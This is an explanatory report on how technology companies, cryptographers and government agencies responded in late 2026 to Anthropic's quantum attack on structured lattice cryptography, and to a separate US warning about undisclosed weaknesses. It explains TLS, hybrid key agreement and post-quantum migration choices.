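# How technology companies and users responded to Claude's lattice cryptography finding

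## What Claude found and which encryption it concerns

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest standards for protecting data against quantum computers. Unreleased versions of Claude, the company's family of AI models, had found the results. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves the kind of problem those standards rely on faster than any previously known method, but only when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. The papers followed days of rumour that an AI laboratory had broken the internet's encryption. Over the next week, software makers, cloud companies, cryptocurrency holders and ordinary phone users had to decide whether to respond.

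Much of that week's confusion came from a separate US government warning, issued on 2 December, about weaknesses in other cryptography. AI companies had reported these weaknesses to the government privately, and nobody has described them in public. Three days after the warning, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) also treat the two announcements as separate, and think the government's has much larger immediate implications.

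### One connection to a bank

When a banking app on a phone connects to the bank's server, the two share no secret at the start, and whoever runs the Wi-Fi can copy or alter what passes between them. Before sending a password, the app must verify that the server belongs to the bank and establish a key that nobody in between has. It does both with public-key cryptography, the methods that let two parties who share no secret agree on a key or prove who they are. The TLS protocol, which also secures websites, coordinates these steps.

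The server proves its identity with a digital signature. The bank keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The server uses the private key to attach a string of digits to a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the string came from the holder of the private key and that the message has not changed on the way. The server first sends a certificate, a small file in which an organisation the phone already trusts has signed a statement that the public key belongs to the bank. It then signs a record of the current conversation, which is different every time, so an impostor cannot reuse an old signature. If the certificate or the signature fails its check, the app drops the connection.

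In the same exchange of messages, the phone and the server agree on a shared secret key, a step called key agreement. In the elliptic-curve version, each side picks a random number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines its own number with the value it receives. Both end up with the same secret. An eavesdropper who copies the two values cannot feasibly work out either number. The server's signature also covers these values, which stops an impostor in the middle from substituting his own.

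Once both ends have a key, they switch to AES, the cipher that scrambles the account numbers and payments themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes AES as the most widely used symmetric cipher, a type in which both ends hold the same key. The July post also reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer scrambling rounds than the real one. The attack does not affect any system in use. Quantum computers do not significantly weaken AES either, so it stays in place when the rest of the connection changes.

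The public-key steps are the ones that have to change. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the older methods for both. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the related difficulty of working back from a result to the secret number that produced it. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in the 1990s, but no such computer exists yet.

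The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography. They are public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and should withstand quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards. Its method for key agreement, ML-KEM, became a standard in August 2024, according to the IETF's *ML-KEM Security Considerations*, a draft guide for protocol designers. In the bank's case, the phone would send a fresh public key, the server would use it to wrap a random secret, and only the phone could unwrap the secret. ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standard for digital signatures, would replace both the signature in the certificate and the one on the conversation.

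### Why the two public-key steps fail differently

Suppose someone records the whole banking session in 2026 and in 2036 gets a machine that can break the key agreement. The recording contains everything the phone and the server sent each other to set up the key, so the attacker can work out the key and read the entire session without breaking AES. This is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, according to a US National Security Agency (NSA) press release that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). How much this matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. Few people will care about a bank balance from ten years earlier, but a medical history or the name of an informant might still interest someone.

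An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2036 cannot go back and impersonate the bank in a session that ended in 2026. The attacker can pose as the bank only from then on, and only to phones that still accept the old kind of signature. New signatures therefore have to be in place before the break, but waiting until then does not add to the damage as it does with encryption, where each year of delay leaves more recorded traffic to decrypt later. Missing the deadline would still be serious, because signatures also vouch for software updates. A forger could send a phone malicious code that it accepts as genuine, and a device that cannot change the key it uses to check updates would be hard to secure.

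Because of this difference, ML-KEM is being deployed ahead of ML-DSA. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM. The messaging apps Signal and iMessage also use it, and OpenSSH, a common tool for logging in to remote machines, can use it. Software libraries are only beginning to support ML-DSA, though a few systems already use it to sign software and certificates.

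Engineers who do not fully trust a new method can run it together with an older one. In a hybrid key agreement, the phone and the server carry out both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange and derive the AES key from both secrets, so an attacker must break both. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recommended hybrids wherever possible and gave TLS as an example. If ML-KEM had a flaw that an ordinary computer could exploit, the elliptic-curve exchange would still protect the key. It would not protect the key against a large quantum computer, and this limit matters for the lattice papers because security would then depend entirely on ML-KEM.

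The same essay called for cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly. It responded to an earlier scare, in which a researcher named Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices and reviewers then found a fatal mistake in the ninth step of his argument. The essay considered what would have happened if nobody had found the mistake yet. A system with its encryption method built into many places would have taken years to change, while an agile one could have switched with an update.

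### What the lattice papers contain

In two dimensions, a lattice is the set of points where the lines of a slanted grid cross, and it is easy to find the crossing nearest a given spot by eye. In hundreds of dimensions, this becomes extremely hard without a particularly convenient description of the grid, which can serve as a secret key. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) relays a similar explanation from MIT Technology Review that lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are simple to navigate with the key and very hard to solve without it.

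The lattices can be structured or unstructured. Describing an unstructured lattice requires writing out all of its numbers, which makes keys large and calculations slow. A structured lattice follows an algebraic pattern, so a short piece of the description generates the rest. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices for this reason, as does FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme. The pattern is also an obvious target for attackers, though it had been little help to them until now. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks make essentially no use of the structure, so both kinds of lattice are equally hard to break with them.

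Claude's algorithm exploits this pattern on a quantum computer to solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that Anthropic's AI models wrote formal versions of the proofs and checked 132 main theorems in the proof-checking program Lean 4. This makes an error like the one that invalidated Chen's attack very unlikely. But Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, rightly warns that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish the security consequences people attach to it. Those also depend on the computing resources the attack would need at the key sizes in use.

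The phrase "asymptotically faster" misleads people about how much computation is needed. It means faster for all problems above some unspecified size. Two invented methods for breaking a key of size *n*, unrelated to the algorithm in the papers, illustrate this. Method A takes 2ⁿ steps, so every extra unit of size doubles the work. Method B takes *n*²⁰ steps, which is enormous even for small keys but eventually grows more slowly.

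| Key size *n* | Method A: 2ⁿ steps | Method B: *n*²⁰ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 500 | about 10¹⁵⁰ | about 10⁵⁴ |

Method B becomes faster than Method A at a key size of 144. If everybody uses keys of size 100, its discovery does not make their encryption easier to break, because Method A is still billions of times faster at that size and is itself too slow to be practical. The discovery does affect a designer who planned to answer future attacks by moving to size 500 and expected that breaking a key would take 10¹⁵⁰ steps, since it now takes 10⁵⁴. If someone later made Method B ten billion times faster, it would overtake Method A at sizes in actual use.

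Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the new method in the lattice papers is far slower than known attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA at the sizes in use. Even those known attacks, Otto adds, are far too slow to matter.

The structure of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keys also works in the standards' favour. Each key consists of several blocks, and the algebraic pattern sits inside each block. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks get larger, but the standards fix the block size at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, points out in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). With more blocks, the new attack needs much more computing power.

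This detail also softened one of the most alarming early readings. Shortly before the release, when he knew little more than the main paper's title, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that some of the main post-quantum methods "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He added that the algorithm was apparently impractical even for someone with a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm. Once the paper was out, he posted an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He said the most important new information was how steeply the required computation grows with extra blocks, and that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce it. His first version was badly misleading about the encryption on people's phones, but it still holds as a statement about theory, since cryptographers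 can no longer assume that these problems become exponentially harder for a quantum computer as the blocks grow.

Anthropic said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The company tried to turn the method into a practical threat to widely deployed systems and failed. It still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. However, Newsroom America reports that the company has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, and takes the result as a limited signal that someone may find further weaknesses in them.

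The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, according to Otto, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them. It also found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. A theorem that supports the hardness of a problem holds no matter who proved it, but the weight outsiders can give a failed search for attacks depends on how much they know about the effort behind it. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted, and how much effort went into each.

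Other attacks had also weakened the theoretical case for structured lattices shortly before. In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's result from these attacks, which run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The attacks run only slightly faster than exponential time, but they help explain why a company might trust structured lattices a little less without thinking that anyone should stop using them.

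### The review group's assessment

The panel, CIRG, published its assessment on the same day as the papers, so most companies and journalists did not have to judge the findings themselves. CIRG lists 21 members, among them Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, all serving in a personal capacity. They advise on disclosing a break, telling those affected and planning for resilience. The group had become public only the day before the papers came out, amid the rumours, as Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Its sudden appearance, with a statement promised but not yet posted, made some people more nervous. Knodel finds it ironic that observers took a sign of coordination as evidence of catastrophe.

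Several members had had the drafts since 16 November, two weeks before publication. They read the proofs, tried with the help of AI models to reduce the computation the attack needs, and then estimated how much it would take. CIRG wrote that, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, an amount it called "galactic". As an illustration, it gave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations and said that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Written out, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, the figure that circulated in the press, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated to have about 80.

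A quantum operation is also far harder to carry out than an ordinary one, so the attack would be even less practical than these numbers suggest. An MIT cryptographer whom Inquisitr cites said it would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy said that no possible amount of computation would make the finding matter in practice.

These judgements all concern the algorithm as it stood on 30 November. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but leaves open whether they will make the standards themselves easier to break. Algorithms of this kind often become more efficient after publication, when more people work on them. The existing method is so far from breaking the standards that trimming it would not be enough. An attacker would probably need a new idea, most obviously one that deals with the computation that extra blocks require.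 Nobody has shown whether such an idea is possible. Ryan therefore wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standards' keys, and expects this to take weeks or months.

CIRG advised organisations to keep replacing RSA and elliptic-curve methods with post-quantum ones in working systems. An organisation that paused over a doubt about ML-KEM would go on relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group also recommended the highest security level that each application can support, agile systems, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A hybrid of two post-quantum methods with different designs would leave a quantum attacker with two problems to solve, which addresses the weakness of pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. As Otto mentions, NIST has already picked a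 backup for key agreement called HQC, which is built on different mathematics. The group wants NIST and other standards bodies to prioritise further alternatives, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

The experts differed slightly in emphasis. Ryan told engineers who already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or settings could itself expose data. He suggested that those who had yet to deploy them watch for guidance from standards bodies. NIST had not yet commented, but it issued a statement two days later, dated 3 December (NIST, 2026). According to Soghoian's (2026) summary in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and told organisations to accelerate their migration aggressively.

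### Events from 16 November to 5 December 2026

- **16 November (lattice papers):** Anthropic shares drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government.
- **26 November (rumour, no finding identified):** Nature runs a story on a possible cryptographic breakthrough, as Knodel recounts.
- **28 November (rumour, no finding identified):** The Guardian reports that AI laboratories hold significant unpublished cryptography findings, according to Otto.
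- **29 November (lattice papers):** News of the review group's formation spreads.
- **30 November (lattice papers):** Anthropic publishes the four papers, and the review group its assessment.
- **2 December (undisclosed weaknesses):** US agencies issue their warning, which Matishak and Martin (2026) cover in *Feds*.
- **2 December (undisclosed weaknesses):** Eight companies back the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
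- **3 December (lattice papers, on Soghoian's reading):** NIST affirms its confidence in the post-quantum standards.
- **5 December (undisclosed weaknesses):** Anthropic and OpenAI state that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

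## The first reactions: a false rumour and the vendors' reassurances

Over the weekend before the papers were published, people worried about a false rumour that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a widely used size of RSA key. The papers are about lattices, the basis of RSA's replacement. When they came out, vendors had to calm customers who had spent two days reading about RSA, and then explain why they should keep moving to the replacement despite a weakness in the theory behind it.

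### How a lattice result became an RSA rumour

The rumour grew out of a real lead. In late November Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking, and that several reliable sources had told him so. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Elon Musk and others spread the story, and it became a more specific claim that an AI had found a much faster way to factor large numbers.

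An RSA-2048 key contains a number of 617 decimal digits. Shor's algorithm could factor it on a quantum computer in polynomial time, which means the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. The rumoured method would do the same on an ordinary computer. But a polynomial-time method might not have broken any real keys. Method B in the earlier table, for example, runs in polynomial time but is useless at a key size of 100.

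The claim was easier to believe in November 2026 than a year before. Newsroom America points to an Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and to a Google DeepMind report that supervised AI agents had found two weaknesses in systems using 1,024-bit RSA. In September, an Anthropic engineer had also used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. This sounds closest to the rumour but gives it little support, because Claude coordinated the computing capacity and did not discover a new algorithm. With the best published method for ordinary computers, factoring a 617-digit number takes billions of times more work than factoring a 270-digit one.

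On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to the website of the review group, CIRG. The page was a placeholder for a statement that the group had not yet published, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. Readers could tell that a panel of prominent cryptographers was about to comment on something, and they began guessing what it was. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, remarked on the stream of speculation. Later that day Musk, whose X account is one of the most widely read in the world, replied to a post there claiming that a leading AI laboratory might have cracked RSA-2048, and wrote that he had "heard this from a few people". The times encoded in X's post numbers show that Weis shared the link at about 08:30 UTC and Musk replied some nine hours later, at about 17:40.

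Musk was passing on hearsay, but Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote at about 11:00 UTC on Monday that he had obtained a copy of the result Anthropic was about to publish. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces his post. Kobeissi said that the result seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude and did not concern RSA. He declined to say what it did concern, out of courtesy to the researchers. For anyone who trusted him, the post was strong evidence against the rumour, but it did not rule it out completely. It covered only one result from Anthropic, while the rumour was about an unnamed laboratory and Aaronson had also mentioned OpenAI.

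The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then unintentionally gave the rumour some official standing. It told Reuters on Monday that its cryptography experts were reviewing the claim intensively and that it would offer no assessment until they had finished, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). This statement was consistent with the agency having heard only what everyone else had heard and having found nothing yet. Tangermann's article nevertheless ran under a headline saying that the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked". Readers who had seen the BSI raise its threat level for IT systems earlier in the month could easily have believed it.

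Better information was already coming out on Monday, when three people told Reuters that Anthropic planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, but did not say whether the discovery posed an immediate threat. Constantin adds that a US government source told New Scientist the work was theoretical, and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption. By Tuesday, the German news agency dpa-AFX had reported in *Gerüchte um geknackte Verschlüsselung entkräftet* ("Rumours of cracked encryption refuted", 2026) that experts were giving the all-clear.

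The rumour misstated the result's mathematics and the kind of computer involved, and it presented a theorem as a working tool. No laboratory has publicly claimed to have broken RSA-2048. The weaknesses behind the government's warning of 2 December are undisclosed, so they cannot support the rumour either.

Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had told Nature that a company with a practical attack should announce that the attack exists, withhold the details, and give the world time to move to something safer. The weekend showed a difficulty with this advice, because the placeholder page was an announcement without details, and people assumed it was about the most frightening target they could think of. A company that follows Yu's advice would at least have to name the method it has broken, so that users know what to move away from.

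### Cloudflare's reassurance

Anthropic announced the papers at about 23:00 UTC on 30 November. Cloudflare responded two hours later, while it was still Monday evening in the United States. The company sits between a large number of websites and their visitors and encrypts the connections on both sides, so its customers had reason to ask about the attacks. The new attacks need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, so Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concludes that customers' encrypted data and internet connections remain safe.

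The lack of a machine that can run the lattice attack would not be enough by itself to reassure users. No existing machine can run Shor's algorithm against RSA or elliptic curves either, yet Cloudflare has spent almost a decade urging the industry to replace them. Someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when the hardware exists. If the lattice attack needed only a large quantum computer and a few weeks of running time, the papers would be disastrous, because ML-KEM would be in the same position as the methods it replaces.

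The running time is therefore what matters, and a rough check with CIRG's figures shows that Cloudflare's comparison greatly understates it. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, or 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. A quantum computer that carried out a billion billion operations every second, a very generous assumption, would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ in that time. CIRG's illustrative figure is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, or about 10³⁰¹. The machine would need more than 10²⁶⁵ times the age of the galaxy to complete them. A billion such machines working in parallel would still need more than 10²⁵⁶ times its age.

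The headline's "still safe" applies only to connections that use post-quantum encryption. In the spring, heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* put their share at over 65 percent of human traffic to Cloudflare, which left up to 35 percent relying on the older methods alone. The lattice papers don't make this older traffic any less safe than it was in November, but an attacker with a future quantum computer could read it.

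Customers had little to change at Cloudflare. The company has enabled post-quantum encryption by default since 2022, and heise reported that customers would not need to change any settings for the planned move to post-quantum signatures. A connection is protected only if the visitor's browser or app also supports the encryption, which a website owner cannot control. Since September, Cloudflare's traffic statistics and logs have shown owners which connections are protected, as Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) describes. Owners worried by Anthropic's papers could check there, and a low share of protected connections would be a better reason for concern than the papers.

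On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, partly because AI was speeding up research. Cloudflare had just told customers not to worry about the new methods, and the earlier deadline was compatible with that reassurance because its purpose was to get rid of the old methods sooner.

### What security teams were told to do

Anthropic's message gave security teams nothing new to fix, and two days later the company joined the call for a faster migration. CIRG gave more specific advice, urging organisations to continue migrating, choose high security levels, use hybrids and stay able to switch algorithms. The trade and business press mostly repeated this advice. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits*, led with experts urging companies not to put off their upgrades. Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings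 put future encryption under scrutiny*, concluded that security needs to be adaptable. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack*, told security teams that the current NIST standards hold and described what to check during migration.

Most of this work depends on the dull first step of finding where an organisation uses cryptography. A bank may have RSA in its website, cash machines, backup software and a supplier's equipment that nobody has opened in years. It cannot replace RSA in places it does not know about, and having to search for them slows the switch. In September, two months before the papers, Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) described CryptoLabe, an internal AI tool that searches the company's code for cryptography and shows which parts depend on it. If a company with Cloudflare's expertise needs a special tool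 to find its own cryptography, a hospital or a regional bank should expect the search to take a long time.

The list also helps an organisation decide what to replace first. Pete Membrey, chief research officer at the VPN company ExpressVPN, suggests thinking about what must stay secret for ten years, such as a merger, a patient's history or a journalist's source (*AI and encryption*, 2026). Systems that carry such information over networks should get post-quantum key agreement early.

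ML-KEM comes in three sizes, with two, three and four blocks. CIRG's advice to choose a high security level guards against both ordinary progress and improvements to Claude's algorithm, because extra blocks hinder the known attacks as well as the new one. Ryan's advice at Trail of Bits, that engineers who already use ML-KEM should leave it alone for now, is compatible with this because it concerns existing systems. A team setting up a new system can easily pick a larger size, while a team with a working system would take on the risk of a hasty change to defend against an attack that nobody can carry out.

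### Whether to keep adopting lattice standards

Almost everyone told companies to keep adopting ML-KEM, even though it relies on structured lattices, which Anthropic now trusts less than it did. This advice looks odd to a manager with a budget, because companies do not normally speed up a purchase after learning that the product is slightly less reliable than advertised.

The case for waiting is stronger than most of that week's coverage suggested. Migration is expensive, and a company that moves to ML-KEM now might have to move again if someone finds a practical attack. New findings are also coming quickly. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* recounts that in July Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, which it had found with another Claude model. That attack did not affect the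 other NIST schemes, and the lattice papers followed four months later. CIRG expects improvements to the new algorithm soon. Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that findings of this kind are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist. Lean can check the proofs, but nobody can run the attack on a real quantum computer and time it, so estimates of the resources it needs have to come from analysis.

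Membrey gives the usual reply, that the new encryption may be less certain than people had hoped but the old kind is certain to fail once a large enough quantum computer exists. ExpressVPN builds post-quantum encryption into its own connections, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, his figures show that estimates of the quantum computer needed to break the old encryption have fallen. In 2012 researchers thought that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million, and in 2025 Google put it at under a million, running for less than a week. The best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits.

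Elliptic curves look less secure than lattices. In the spring of 2026 Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for breaking them. It kept the algorithm secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that it had the algorithm without revealing it. On the same day the company Oratomic estimated that a machine built from neutral atoms could break P-256, one of the most common curves, with only 10,000 qubits. Cloudflare called that number shockingly low. Going from hundreds of good qubits to 10,000 is a hard engineering problem that several well-funded companies are working on, whereas no engineering programme could supply the operations that the lattice attack needs.

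A hybrid makes the comparison even simpler, because a company does not have to rely on the new method alone. The table shows whether someone who records a session today could read it later, depending on how the two ends agreed on their key and what happens in the meantime. The last column assumes that HQC, NIST's backup method, remains secure.

| What happens later | Elliptic curve alone | ML-KEM alone | Elliptic curve + ML-KEM | ML-KEM + HQC |
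| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quantum computer breaks elliptic curves, and ML-KEM holds | Readable | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Someone breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, and elliptic curves hold | Protected | Readable | Protected | Protected |
| Quantum computers break both elliptic curves and ML-KEM | Readable | Readable | Readable | Protected |

A session protected by both ML-KEM and an elliptic curve is never easier to read than one protected by the curve alone, and in the first row of the table, adding ML-KEM keeps the session secret. The lattice papers make the third row somewhat more likely than it seemed before, which reduces the benefit of adding ML-KEM but doesn't make it harmful.

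A small calculation shows roughly how much the hybrid helps. Let *p* be the chance that a quantum computer able to break elliptic curves arrives while the data is still sensitive, and *q* the chance that, if it does, someone can also break ML-KEM on a quantum computer in that time. Ignoring attacks from ordinary computers, the data is exposed with probability *p* under an elliptic curve alone and *p* × *q* under the hybrid. Membrey cites a Global Risk Institute survey in which experts gave average odds of between 28 and 49 percent that such a machine would arrive within ten years. Someone alarmed by the papers might set *q* at one half, a very pessimistic guess, but the hybrid would still reduce the exposure from 28–49 percent to 14–25 percent. With *q* at one in ten, the exposure falls to 3–5 percent. Only someone certain that ML-KEM will be broken while the data is still sensitive would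 expect no benefit from adding it.

Hybrids have drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. In the middle size, ML-KEM adds a little over a kilobyte to the messages in each direction, while an elliptic-curve value takes about 32 bytes. It also adds new code, which will have bugs. A careless migration could do more harm this year than a quantum computer will, but that is a reason to test the migration carefully rather than stay with elliptic curves. The fear of paying for two migrations is somewhat exaggerated. If a company has listed its cryptography and made it replaceable, most of that work carries over to the next method. A second migration would be expensive if the first had built ML-KEM into every product as firmly as RSA was.

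A company could instead skip ML-KEM and use a method with a different basis. Unstructured lattices are the obvious candidate after the other three papers, but FrodoKEM, the best-known key-agreement method based on them, has public keys of about 10 to 22 kilobytes, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 for ML-KEM. The difference would matter little to a bank connecting two data centres, but it would matter to a service that opens millions of short connections to phones. HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, also sends several times more data than ML-KEM. When NIST chose HQC in March 2025, it expected to finish the standard in 2027, and products would take longer. Until then, a company that waited for HQC would be protecting its traffic with elliptic curves alone, to avoid an attack on ML-KEM that may never become practical.

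It is better to use these methods alongside ML-KEM, as in the last column of the table. CIRG had this kind of hybrid in mind, and Membrey likewise tells businesses to switch now without trusting the new encryption alone. For most websites, an elliptic curve with ML-KEM is enough for now, because it is available today and a later update can change it. For an intelligence service or a hospital archive whose data must stay secret for decades, the extra kilobytes of a second post-quantum method seem worthwhile.

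Waiting makes the most sense for digital signatures, because a delay does not expose past sessions. A wrong choice can also last longer. If a manufacturer permanently builds the key that checks software updates into a car or an industrial controller, nobody may be able to replace it for 20 years. Such a manufacturer has good reason to hesitate over ML-DSA, and it already has an alternative. In 2024 NIST also standardised SLH-DSA, which uses no lattices and relies instead on hash functions, the one-way scrambling functions that cryptographers have studied for decades. Its signatures take between 8 and 50 kilobytes, against 2 to 5 for ML-DSA. The larger size would slow down a busy website, but it matters little for a car that checks a software update a few times a year.

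## The joint call by eight companies and the warning it answered

Late on Wednesday 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, eight large technology companies published a two-sentence joint statement. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle wrote that they strongly supported that day's US government guidance, which urged organisations to move to the algorithms in NIST's post-quantum standards and to speed up the migration "as soon as possible". They also said they were working to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet. Several of the companies are rivals, and they rarely make joint statements. Together they make the operating systems on almost every phone and laptop and run the largest cloud services, so they will have to do much of the migration work themselves.

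The companies addressed all organisations that run computer systems, from banks to town councils, and asked nothing of private users. They set no deadline, and "as soon as possible" could mean next spring for a cloud company and the mid-2030s for a hospital whose scanners run on old software. They named no algorithms, but this matters little because NIST's list is short. The lack of specific commitments is a bigger gap, because a company could sign the statement without changing its own plans. Some of the eight did announce new dates the same week.

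The companies also did not explain why they had suddenly agreed on this. They mentioned neither AI nor any newly found weakness, and the reason appeared only in what the government had published a few hours earlier.

### Whether SpaceX signed

Some accounts list nine companies. Robinson, in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, adds SpaceX, run by Elon Musk, who had helped spread the RSA rumour a few days earlier. The article is undated, so it cannot by itself establish when SpaceX joined.

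The dated sources narrow down when the count rose from eight to nine. OpenAI's copy of the statement, dated 2 December, lists eight companies, without SpaceX. Four reports published on 3 December, between 2:48 a.m. and just after 4 p.m. Eastern time, give the same eight: *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies* (Oreskovic, 2026); *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story; *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift* (Alspach, 2026); and *Tech giants, AI labs back push to accelerate post-quantum cryptography adoption* (Deutscher, 2026). Eddy (2026) counted nine in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, published by 8:16 the next morning.

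SpaceX therefore probably added its name on 3 December or early on 4 December, after the others had published. The exact time is uncertain because Robinson labelled her article a developing story, so she may have written it on Thursday morning, and because the companies' separate copies may have differed for a day. The joint call had eight signatories when it was published on 2 December.

### What the government published on 2 December

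Three US agencies had issued a joint statement earlier on Wednesday. They were the NSA, which protects classified American networks and also spies on foreign ones; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and industry defend their systems; and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. In the version the NSA posted, the agencies call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. They wrote that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Their current assessment, reached in consultation with the companies, was that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Even so, they wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly, and said the administration was bringing together AI developers,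 cloud providers, chip makers and operators of critical infrastructure to do it.

The NSA also issued its own notice. ABC News quotes its judgement that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, amount to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) pointed out that afternoon that the agency also did not say whether the companies had told it anything beyond what was already public.

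Many people saw a contradiction. Users on X quoted the joint statement to anyone who sounded alarmed, while others pointed to the admission that cryptography in current use was affected. Oreskovic found the combination confusing and reports that observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived. The coverage made it harder to see that there were two documents. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) puts the reassuring phrase and the alarming one in consecutive paragraphs, and a reader could easily take them for parts of the same text. Futurism, a technology news site, ran a headline saying AI labs had "Broken Major Encryption Protocols", which goes well beyond anything the NSA had said.

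The two descriptions are compatible, because "immediate and widespread" describes how soon the harm might come and how many people it might reach, while "significant" describes how bad it would be for those affected. The agencies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Strictly speaking, the threat could still be widespread but years away, or immediate but limited to a few targets. Anthropic and OpenAI removed some of this ambiguity three days later by saying there was no immediate threat to the public.

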